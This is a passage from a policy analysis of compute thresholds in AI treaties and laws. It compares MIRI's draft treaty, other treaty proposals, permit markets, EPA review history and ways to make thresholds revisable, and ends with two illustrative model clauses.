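The ban was meant to leave a margin for better algorithms, but the margin is thin. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^24 operations would match a 2025 run of 3 × 10^24 after one year and one of 9 × 10^24 after two. MIRI expected a treaty to take one or two years to start, and noted recent evidence of faster progress. By December 2026, a year after the draft, much of the margin was probably gone. It is unclear whether this makes the limit unsafe. MIRI hopes the best models made before the treaty will be below the dangerous level, but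 isn't sure by how much, and thinks current models may already be close to some dangerous capabilities.

The separate limit of 10^23 operations on extra training mainly concerns models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and people had downloaded many of them. Governments couldn't stop people using those models, but they could prevent large modifications. The limit is stricter for models trained with more compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, it allows extra training equal to about 0.3 per cent of the original. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, it allows 10 per cent, and OpenAI probably needed less than that to turn GPT-4o into o1.

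The lowest limit, 10^22 operations, is high enough that hobbyists wouldn't break the rules by accident. Higher limits would be easier to inspect for, because a run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10^24 on 1,000. MIRI gave little weight to this advantage.

### Two countries with a veto

The treaty's technical body would test models trained within the limits to see whether the limits still worked. Its director-general could then propose new limits. An Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, would oversee the body, and either country could veto a change.

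In an emergency the director-general could change a limit at once, but only for 30 days. For example, if tests showed that 5 × 10^23 operations were enough to train a dangerous model, the director-general could lower the ban to 3 × 10^23. If either country refused to approve the change within 30 days, the limit would return to 10^24, and the dangerous model could be legal again if the inspectors approved it.

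Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the limits against short-term pressure to relax them. But the same requirement makes the limits just as hard to tighten. If algorithms keep improving despite the research ban, an unchanged limit allows more capable models every year. A country that wants looser rules can then get them by vetoing every revision.

The council could also amend the treaty by consensus, without other members ratifying the change. Replacing training compute with another quantity would therefore need the same two votes as changing the number, which is a weakness because the two voters are rivals. This procedure is much simpler than the climate talks' consensus of nearly 200 governments, but less representative than the ozone treaty's adjustment vote, since other members could only make recommendations.

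The draft requires a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues note that governments have never amended the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Outer Space Treaty, but have adapted the first through conferences and supplemented the second with new treaties. They suggest copying the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure for technical changes, which is easier than its procedure for amendments.

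### Other limits and other revisers

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals published since 2023. The thresholds at which international rules would begin ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a 10,000-fold difference. Nearly all the proposals acknowledged that their thresholds would need revising.

One of the earliest proposed AI treaties was a 2023 draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil for a global compute cap. It would regulate AI above 10^21 operations and ban it above 10^24. Miotti and Wasil call these thresholds imperfect proxies and acknowledge that dangerous AI will need fewer operations over time. Governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban, and a future international agency would adjust both thresholds. The draft doesn't specify how governments would vote. If they followed the usual practice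 of consensus, a single country might be able to block a change.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which resembles domestic law more closely. Developers could train models above a compute threshold if they accepted audits of the model, their security and their management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The abstract describes the treaty's structure as flexible and able to adapt to new research, but doesn't give a figure for the threshold or a voting rule.

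*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would use chip registers, licences and limits built into hardware to prevent training above a threshold. The threshold could start at 10^25 operations, for example. An expert panel would meet regularly to revise the threshold, and regulators would have the power to act quickly, as the European Commission does under the AI Act.

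Al Ramiah and colleagues also suggest that the panel could run a broad set of capability tests and lower the ceiling when a model reached a given score with fewer operations than before. If the ceiling were 10^25 and a new model matched the best existing one with a fifth of the operations, the panel might lower the ceiling to 2 × 10^24, or further to allow for errors in the tests. The experts would still have to agree on which tests to use, which Al Ramiah and colleagues leave to further research.

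| Proposal | Limit | Who would revise it | Voting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | ban above 10^24 | technical body and Executive Council | United States and China can each veto |
| Miotti and Wasil | regulation above 10^21, ban above 10^24 | yearly conference, later an agency | none given |
| Scholefield and colleagues | audits above a compute threshold | not named in the abstract | none in the abstract |
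| Al Ramiah and colleagues | pause above a threshold, with 10^25 as an example | expert panel | none in their discussion of thresholds |

The MIRI draft is the only one of the four that sets out a full decision procedure. The others mostly explain why the compute limit will need to change.

### How a ban differs from a filter

Domestic AI laws use training compute to decide which developers must test and report on their models. If the European threshold is too low, the developer of a harmless model has extra paperwork but can still sell it, whereas a treaty ban with the same flaw would stop anyone from training that model. If the treaty limit is too high, there may be no later check to catch the mistake. Heim and Koessler defended training compute as a first filter because tests would follow, but a ban removes that second stage. The MIRI draft keeps the second stage only in the monitored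 band, where officials could pause a training run if the model showed worrying abilities.

A treaty limit also affects the balance between countries, because a higher limit favors those with many chips and a lower one favors those that get better results from fewer operations. The MIRI draft would allow continued use of models made before the treaty, so the country with the best old models would start ahead. Raising the 10^23 limit would help that country improve its old models, while raising the 10^24 limit would help its rival train new ones. Even a technically justified revision could therefore look like an attempt to gain an advantage.

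Rival countries have agreed on numerical limits in past arms control treaties. Scher and colleagues cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships by displacement and required navies to scrap dozens of them, and the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. They argue that a number prevents disputes over vaguer wording. But each training operation yields more capability as algorithms improve, while the destructive power of a kiloton stays the same.

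Inspection could make the measured quantity hard to replace. Ansari describes proposals for chips that count their own operations. In one, small security circuits deduct from an allowance with each authorised computation. Developing such meters would take chip companies between 18 months and 4 years, and getting enough of the new chips into use would take another 4 years. If governments then decided to limit memory use or the computation used to answer queries, they might have to wait years for new hardware.

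The risk of lock-in depends on how the monitoring system is designed. Ansari notes that H100 chips already have counters for operations, memory accesses, data transfers and power use, although the chips' owners could tamper with these counters. A system that recorded several quantities from the start would make it easier for governments to change the rule later. Chip registries and inspectors would also remain useful whatever governments decided to count.

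### Tradeable compute permits

Governments could ration large training runs instead of banning them. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a World Economic Forum article by Christoph, proposes a cap on the total compute available for high-stakes training in a given period. Developers would obtain tradable permits for a share of that total. Independent evaluators would set a risk multiplier for each developer, so safer companies would pay less for the same run. A run of 10^26 operations would need permits for 8 × 10^25 operations at a multiplier of 0.8, and for 1.5 × 10^26 at a multiplier of 1.5.

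A permit market relies on a stronger assumption about compute than a threshold does. It treats ten runs of 10^25 operations as equal to one run of 10^26, although the single large run may produce a far more capable model. The multiplier could partly correct for this, but only if evaluators could judge the risk before training. Christoph accepts that compute is not the same as harm and that developers might split their work to avoid the rules.

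Christoph doesn't discuss this, but permits would probably give their owners a stake in how compute is counted. Suppose a company holds permits for 10^26 operations and plans to use 8 × 10^25 on pre-training and 2 × 10^25 on reasoning training. If regulators decided to count reasoning training three times over, because it adds more capability per operation, the company would need permits for 1.4 × 10^26. It would have to buy more permits or shrink the model, so it would have good reason to oppose the change even if the new count was more accurate.

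Permit owners would sometimes disagree about the cap, since a company with spare permits would gain if a tighter cap raised their price. But few owners would welcome a switch from compute to another quantity, because it could make their permits worthless unless governments agreed on a conversion rate. Traders in carbon credits similarly depend on GWP100.

Europe's carbon market suggests that this stake need not prevent all change. According to Christoph, regulators issued too many permits after the market opened in 2005, prices crashed, and regulators later tightened the cap. Emissions covered by the scheme have since fallen by about 47 per cent. This is evidence that regulators can change the number of permits over owners' objections, but it doesn't show that they can change the unit. Owners would have less to lose from a new unit if permits expired after a year.

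### The Finnish and Norwegian initiative

In September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies for mandatory testing before release, and asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". It has no compute limit and doesn't define the capability thresholds.

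Leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission had signed the call when it was published. A day later, leaders from 21 countries had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The launch list includes Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but not the United States or China. Without those two countries, a limit would not bind most of the leading developers.

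Governments have issued further statements, but no treaty text. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that on 9 November Finland joined other governments and AI companies in Paris in promising to check the strongest models for dangerous abilities and to pass on warnings when something goes seriously wrong. Three days later, Britain and Norway agreed to cooperate on testing and on international rules. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which sets out their agreement, creates no legal obligations and contains no metric. Norway also plans to make the safety of advanced AI its main focus when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

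If the new institution had to act before a model was trained, it could not rely on capability thresholds and would need a proxy such as training compute. Its members might adopt 10^25 or 10^26 operations, which are already in domestic law, without asking whether a number chosen for reporting suits an international limit. Climate negotiators similarly used an index they found in an IPCC report.

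## How to write a metric into law so that it can be revised

Most people who draft AI rules accept that compute thresholds will need updating. Fewer specify who should update them, how often, or whether to raise or lower them. The direction depends on what the threshold is for, so a law has to settle the threshold's purpose before it sets out a procedure for revising it.

### Which way the number should move

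Suppose a legislature set a threshold of 10^25 training operations at the end of 2023 and updates it at the end of 2026. The new threshold is

T = 10^25 × g³

where g is the factor by which the number should change each year. The table gives three possible purposes and the result for each.

| Purpose | Assumed yearly change (g) | Threshold at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the largest training runs | × 4.5 | 9 × 10^26 |
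| Spare developers below a fixed computing budget | × 1.4, as operations per dollar double every two years | 3 × 10^25 |
| Cover every model of the same capability | ÷ 3, as training becomes more efficient | 4 × 10^23 |

The yearly rates are assumptions, but the purposes would conflict even if progress were much slower. If the largest training runs only doubled each year and efficiency improved by 50% a year, the highest threshold would still be 27 times the lowest after three years.

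A legislature might also want to hold risk, rather than capability, constant. Heim and Koessler point out that such a threshold would need to fall at most as fast as algorithms improve. If software companies got better at stopping cyberattacks, for example, a model that was dangerous in 2023 might be tolerable in 2026, and the threshold could fall more slowly or even rise. Heim and Koessler also think the AI Act's drafters may have misunderstood "increased hardware efficiency", which the Act lists as a reason for updating the threshold. Cheaper computing lets more companies reach a threshold, but it does not make a model trained with 10^25 operations more dangerous.

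Arnold and Bernardo recommend a purpose clause that limits future updates to the threshold. One of their examples would restrict updates to covering models that are the most advanced in at least one domain or that substantially increase a named risk. Under another, the regulator would exclude models it confidently believes pose little risk. The clauses are meant to reassure legislators who fear that an agency will apply the law too broadly, but they can also guide the regulator on whether to raise or lower the threshold. The "or" in the first example weakens that guidance, because following the most advanced models raises the threshold, while covering a named risk may require lowering it. A law with both aims would do better with two thresholds, such as a low one for a short notification and a high one for safety tests.

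### Delegating the power

The simplest way to make a number revisable is to let an official or agency change it without a new law. American agencies normally publish a draft rule and take comments before the rule takes effect. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes how Congress could speed up changes further by expressly allowing interim rules, which take effect before the agency takes comments.

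Arnold and Bernardo suggest ways to ease legislators' worries about delegating to an agency. Fixed procedures would make changes less sudden, a purpose clause would stop the agency from extending its own reach, and funding, data and outside experts would help it choose a good number.

A power to revise a metric may go unused. Article 51(3) of the AI Act obliges the European Commission to update the Act's threshold when necessary, but the threshold still appears unchanged. The power may also be too narrow. Congress let the President raise the MTOPS level for computer exports, after a waiting period, but gave no explicit power to replace MTOPS itself. A delegation should therefore let the regulator change the counting method as well as the threshold and, under stricter conditions, replace the quantity being measured.

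### Scheduled reviews

A law can also require officials to review the metric by a certain date. In *Periodic Retrospective Review* (2021), the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommends more frequent reviews where technology changes quickly or the original estimates were uncertain. It recommends less frequent reviews where they are expensive or where people have made investments that depend on the rule. It also recommends that agencies publish their data in a form that lets outsiders repeat the analysis.

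For compute thresholds, the first two considerations matter most. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.5-fold a year, it doubles in about six months and grows 20-fold in two years. Over five years, a common review interval in other fields, it would grow more than 1,800-fold. Heim and Koessler suggest checking at least every couple of months whether the threshold needs to change. Erben and colleagues use a six-month interval as an example. With that interval, the regulator would have to allow for the next doubling each time it set the threshold, so that the threshold still covered the right models six months later.

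Officials should also have to explain a decision to keep the number unchanged. Otherwise nobody outside the agency can tell whether it compared the alternatives or did nothing.

### How often reviews happen

Since 1978, American presidents have ordered agencies to review their old rules, with little visible result. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) examines 32 federal initiatives for revising existing rules, mostly on health, safety and the environment. Only five both committed the government to fresh reviews and gathered new evidence for them. They covered air quality, aircraft safety, medicines, and human and animal nutrition.

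Many of the other 27 existed formally but did little in practice. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and McCray and colleagues couldn't confirm that any of those reviews had taken place. Some agencies changed rules without collecting evidence, and others collected it but didn't change any rules. The federal road safety agency, for instance, published studies on how well its rules had worked, but its staff didn't know of any rule it had changed as a result.

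*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites a more encouraging survey of agencies, conducted for ACUS. All the agencies said periodic reviews had improved their rules at least some of the time, especially where the science was changing. Agencies were more likely to carry out a review when they had a clear interval, such as "at least every five years". The survey collected agencies' opinions of their own work, so it is weaker evidence than McCray and colleagues' search for reviews that had changed something.

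The air quality programme is the most developed of the five that qualified. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on common air pollutants every five years. EPA scientists summarise the research on a pollutant, and a committee of outside specialists checks the summary before policy officials consider whether to change the limit. The reviews often ran late, and several began only after someone sued and a court ordered the agency to start.

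The reviews changed what EPA measured, even though they were late. EPA originally limited all suspended particles in the air because officials were worried about visible black smoke. Studies then linked illness more closely to smaller particles, so EPA switched to particles under 10 micrometres across and later added a limit for those under 2.5, known as PM2.5. Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme to supply evidence for the coming reviews. McCray and colleagues think scheduled reviews encourage this kind of research, because people have little reason to study a question that the government has permanently settled. Governments have updated the GWP100 values used in the climate treaties several times, but they have never replaced the index itself.

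By April 2026, EPA was overdue on reviews for five of the six pollutants, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026), named for the national air quality standards. The carbon monoxide limit dates from 1971, and EPA had last reviewed it in 2011. Environmental groups used to sue over such delays but had stopped because they expected to dislike the outcome of a review under President Trump.

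*Major EPA air rule kicked to Trump's successor* (Guillén, 2026) reports that EPA faced a court-ordered deadline of November 2028 for its decision on nitrogen oxides. In July 2026, EPA and the groups that had sued it agreed to delay the decision until 2029, after Trump leaves office. Ryan Maher, a lawyer for one of the groups, said it was "better to hope for a more favorable future administration".

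A deadline that depends on lawsuits therefore works only while someone with the right to sue wants the review. EPA has also missed most of the other deadlines studied in the same law. *The EPA's Dereliction of Duty*, a paper from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns for less regulation, examined more than 1,000 of them and found that the agency had missed 84 per cent, by an average of 4.3 years. If an AI regulator were as late and the largest training runs kept growing 4.5-fold a year, those runs would be more than 600 times larger when it acted than at the deadline.

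### Expiry dates

Another way to force a decision is to give the number an expiry date, so that it lapses unless officials renew it. People who want to keep the number then have to defend it, whereas normally those who want a change have to make the case.

The effect of an expiry date depends on what happens when the number lapses. If the whole rule disappears, companies that oppose it only have to delay the renewal. If an older number returns, as it would after 30 days under the emergency procedure in MIRI's draft treaty, any government that prefers the older number can wait for it to return. A safer fallback is a number calculated by a formula that the legislature approved in advance.

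Officials may also renew a rule without thinking about it. The record-keeping requirements in the American hiring guidelines were renewed unchanged, which suggests this can happen. An expiry date forces officials to make a decision but doesn't ensure that they consider it carefully, so the law should also require a review before renewal.

### Thresholds that move automatically

A relative threshold adjusts without a new decision. Erben and colleagues give the example of a threshold set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If that run used 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^26. This resembles the proposal to limit computer exports according to the Top 500 list.

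Companies would find such a threshold hard to plan around. A developer that starts a training run of 6 × 10^26 operations would expect the law to apply to its model. If a rival then disclosed a run of 10^28, the threshold would rise to 10^27 and the law would no longer cover the model. The leading company could also hold the threshold down by keeping its largest run secret, which would leave smaller rivals with more duties. A regulator could reduce both problems by calculating the threshold from confidential, audited reports and fixing it for six months at a time.

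A relative threshold follows the size of training runs but does not account for better algorithms. It therefore suits a law about the most advanced models, but not one about a fixed level of capability. Heim and Koessler think regulators should be able to adjust even a relative threshold as they learn which models are risky.

The legislature could instead write a growth rate for the threshold into the law. Companies could then calculate the threshold for any future year, but the rate might be wrong. Suppose the law raised the threshold 4.5-fold a year while the largest training runs grew only threefold. After three years the threshold would be 91 times its original level and the largest runs would be 27 times their original size, so the law would miss some models it was supposed to cover.

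*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes a threshold that adjusts for algorithmic progress, as economists adjust prices for inflation. A law could set the threshold at 10^25 operations "of 2023-level effective compute", and the actual number of operations would fall as training became more efficient. Effective compute is hard to measure, though. If the official estimate of efficiency gains was threefold a year and the true figure was sixfold, the threshold would be eight times too high after three years. The formula also wouldn't account for society becoming better protected against dangerous models.

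Erben and colleagues compare relative thresholds, which they call dynamic, with two other approaches:

| Approach | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic threshold | adjusts to larger training runs without a decision | makes planning harder and misses better algorithms |
| Regular reviews | leave time to consult and weigh evidence | may be too slow, and companies can time their training around them |
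| Ongoing assessment by an expert body | can respond at any time and builds up expertise | needs permanent staff, and companies may face unexpected duties |

They warn that under all three, companies could influence the number through strategic disclosure. They tentatively favour ongoing assessment, because a permanent staff would notice changes in how compute relates to capability that a periodic committee might miss.

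Erben and colleagues' choice makes sense if the body has enough people and wants to act. But the AI Act gives the Commission a continuing duty with no timetable, and the Commission has not set a new number. Officials can monitor the technology continuously and also be required to publish a decision every six months. Erben and colleagues allow for such combinations, and also suggest an emergency procedure for sudden breakthroughs and a minimum period between ordinary changes.

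### Exceptions for individual models

Regulators can correct some of a threshold's errors without moving it. The AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it lets a company argue that its model above the threshold does not pose such risk.

Arnold and Bernardo describe how exemptions could work. A law might release a model from some duties if months of use had not materially added to the risk in question, or if people had stopped using it. The exemption could be temporary or permanent, and the company, an outside auditor or the regulator could decide whether the model qualified. Letting companies decide would be fastest, but New York's experience with hiring software shows how easily they can conclude that a law does not apply to them.

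Exceptions work best for a few unusual models. If the threshold is badly out of date, officials have to argue over dozens of cases, each with its own evidence and possibly its own lawsuit. They may then designate no models, so the outdated threshold still determines the outcome in almost every case.

### Reporting a second metric

Changing what a law measures is harder than changing the threshold, partly because officials often have no data on the alternative. A law can provide that data by requiring companies to report a second metric that has no legal effect at first. For example, AI developers could report how much computation their models use to answer a standard set of questions, or how much they spend on research. After two years, officials could work out which companies a rule based on the second metric would cover and compare the results with safety tests.

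Climate policy has a partial precedent, since governments may already report emissions under other metrics as supplemental information. But McCray and colleagues describe road safety studies which show that officials can collect information for years without using it. A reporting requirement needs a deadline for deciding whether to adopt the second metric or stop collecting it.

The trial also requires care over what is published. Journalists turned California's disengagement reports into misleading rankings. An AI regulator could publish only totals during the trial and keep individual companies' figures confidential.

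### Applying changes to future models

A company that complied with the law when it started training a model has a fair complaint if the threshold is lowered before training ends. The Kyoto Protocol protected countries from a similar problem by applying revised GWP values only to emission limits adopted after the revision. An AI law could likewise apply a lower threshold only to training that starts after a certain date.

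Training typically takes two to six months, so about six months' notice would protect most runs already in progress. But companies plan their infrastructure up to a year ahead. Erben and colleagues suggest publishing a projected range for future thresholds, which would not bind the regulator but would let developers know what to expect unless something unusual happened.

This protection lets a developer that hears of a lower threshold hurry to start training before it applies, and it leaves older models outside the new rule even if they turn out to be dangerous. The starting date may also become hard to define. Erben and colleagues expect some companies to update their models continuously, with no separate training runs. The law could deal with this by counting all the operations that a company adds to a model after the new threshold takes effect.

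A higher threshold needs less protection because it mainly removes duties. It can usually apply at once.

### The case for making revision hard

Stability has value. McCray and colleagues ask whether it is fair to make someone comply with a rule that the government may soon soften or remove. An agency that keeps changing its rules can look weak or open to political pressure, and officials told McCray and colleagues that they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone reopen old ones. The researchers speculate that companies would rather have a poor rule than one that keeps changing and disrupting their plans. Public-interest groups may also prefer to leave old rules alone, because businesses can better afford to fight over them every few years.

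Frequent revision also gives people repeated chances to push for the metric that makes them look best, as some farming groups did with GWP*. A developer that uses training compute efficiently would benefit from a threshold based on training compute, while one with a small research budget would benefit from one based on spending. Each could find respectable technical arguments for its choice.

EPA's limit for PM2.5 shows how a new administration can try to undo its predecessor's decision. In 2020, under Trump, the agency kept the limit at 12 micrograms per cubic metre. In 2024, under Biden, it reconsidered that decision before the next full review and lowered the limit to 9. After Trump returned to office, EPA asked the court to strike down the new limit. The agency also denied that it had the power to revise a limit without a thorough review, according to a petition to the Supreme Court published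 by the Kentucky Attorney General.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the limit of 9 in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), the court held that EPA must complete a thorough review every five years but may revise a limit more often without such a review. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Quick Takes* says the ruling confirms that the agency can act sooner when new science appears.

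Business groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court in August 2026 to review the decision. They argue that EPA must complete a full scientific review and consider costs before it changes a limit early. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA’s Air Rule* (2026), Chamber lawyer Daryl Joseffer warned that the ruling would let "administrations of both parties" overturn rules without fully understanding the science. The Chamber has an interest in keeping the looser limit, but the point about both parties is sound, because a later administration may be able to use the same shortcut to relax a limit.

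These are good reasons to control how revision happens, but weaker reasons to avoid revision. In a fast-moving field, a fixed number doesn't give companies much certainty about who will have duties. The AI Act's threshold covers far more models now than in 2023, although the number never changed. Companies can plan better if they know when the next decision will come, what evidence it will rest on and how much the number can change.

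Changing the quantity being measured carries the greatest risk of self-serving choices, so it should happen less often and require more agreement than changing a threshold. Separating the people who assess the evidence from those who change the rule also helps, as all five of McCray and colleagues' successful programmes did, and the law should protect that separation. In 2018 EPA announced plans to speed up its air quality reviews while disbanding a panel of scientists that had advised on them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards*. If the statute had required the panel, EPA could not have disbanded it so easily.

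### A model clause for a domestic law

The following clause is an invented example for a law that aims to identify the most advanced models. Point 4 includes an automatic fallback because deadlines alone have a poor record.

1. The threshold exists to identify the most advanced general-purpose AI models before their developers train them. Any change must serve that purpose.
2. The threshold starts at the number of training operations in the annex. The regulator publishes the counting rules and may update them.
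3. Every six months, an expert panel independent of the regulator reports on the largest training runs and on any better ways to identify advanced models. It recommends a threshold.
4. Within 60 days of the report, the regulator keeps or changes the threshold and publishes its reasons. If it misses this deadline, the threshold becomes one-tenth of the largest training run in developers' audited reports. No single change may exceed a factor of five.
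5. A higher threshold applies at once. A lower one applies to training that takes place at least six months after the decision.
6. The regulator may designate a dangerous model below the threshold or exempt a harmless one above it. It decides each case within 90 days and gives reasons.
7. Developers above the threshold also report their research spending and the computation their models use on a standard set of questions. These figures create no further duties by themselves.
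8. Every two years, the panel compares training compute with the alternatives. The regulator may then replace it, unless the legislature objects within 90 days.

### A model clause for a treaty

A treaty that limits training may have a different purpose, such as keeping every model below an agreed level of capability. Its limit would then normally fall as algorithms improved, and a country that wanted looser rules could benefit from blocking every change. The clause below, also an illustration, uses the ozone treaty's two-thirds vote to make blocking harder.

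The ozone treaty requires separate majorities of developing countries and of other countries. An AI treaty could instead separate the countries with the most AI chips from the others. The first group would need at least three members, because in a group of two a majority means both, so each would have a veto. Even then, the United States and China might refuse to join a treaty in which other countries could outvote them. If so, governments would have to choose between a limit that is hard to revise and one that doesn't bind the leading developers.

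1. The limit exists to keep AI models below the level of capability described in the annex.
2. Every six months, an international expert panel estimates how many training operations a developer would need to reach that level. It publishes its evidence and its margin of error.
3. Any member may propose a new limit based on the panel's report. Members first seek consensus. If they fail, they may adopt the proposal by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the five members with the most AI chips and a majority of the others.
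4. The new limit binds every member and applies to training that takes place at least three months after the vote.
5. If the panel finds an urgent danger, it may lower the limit immediately. The lower limit stays in force unless members remove it by the vote in point 3.
6. Inspectors record at least one other measure of computation besides training operations. Every four years, members decide by the vote in point 3 whether to replace the metric.
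7. Before a new metric takes effect, members report under both metrics for one year. The old limit stays in force during that year.
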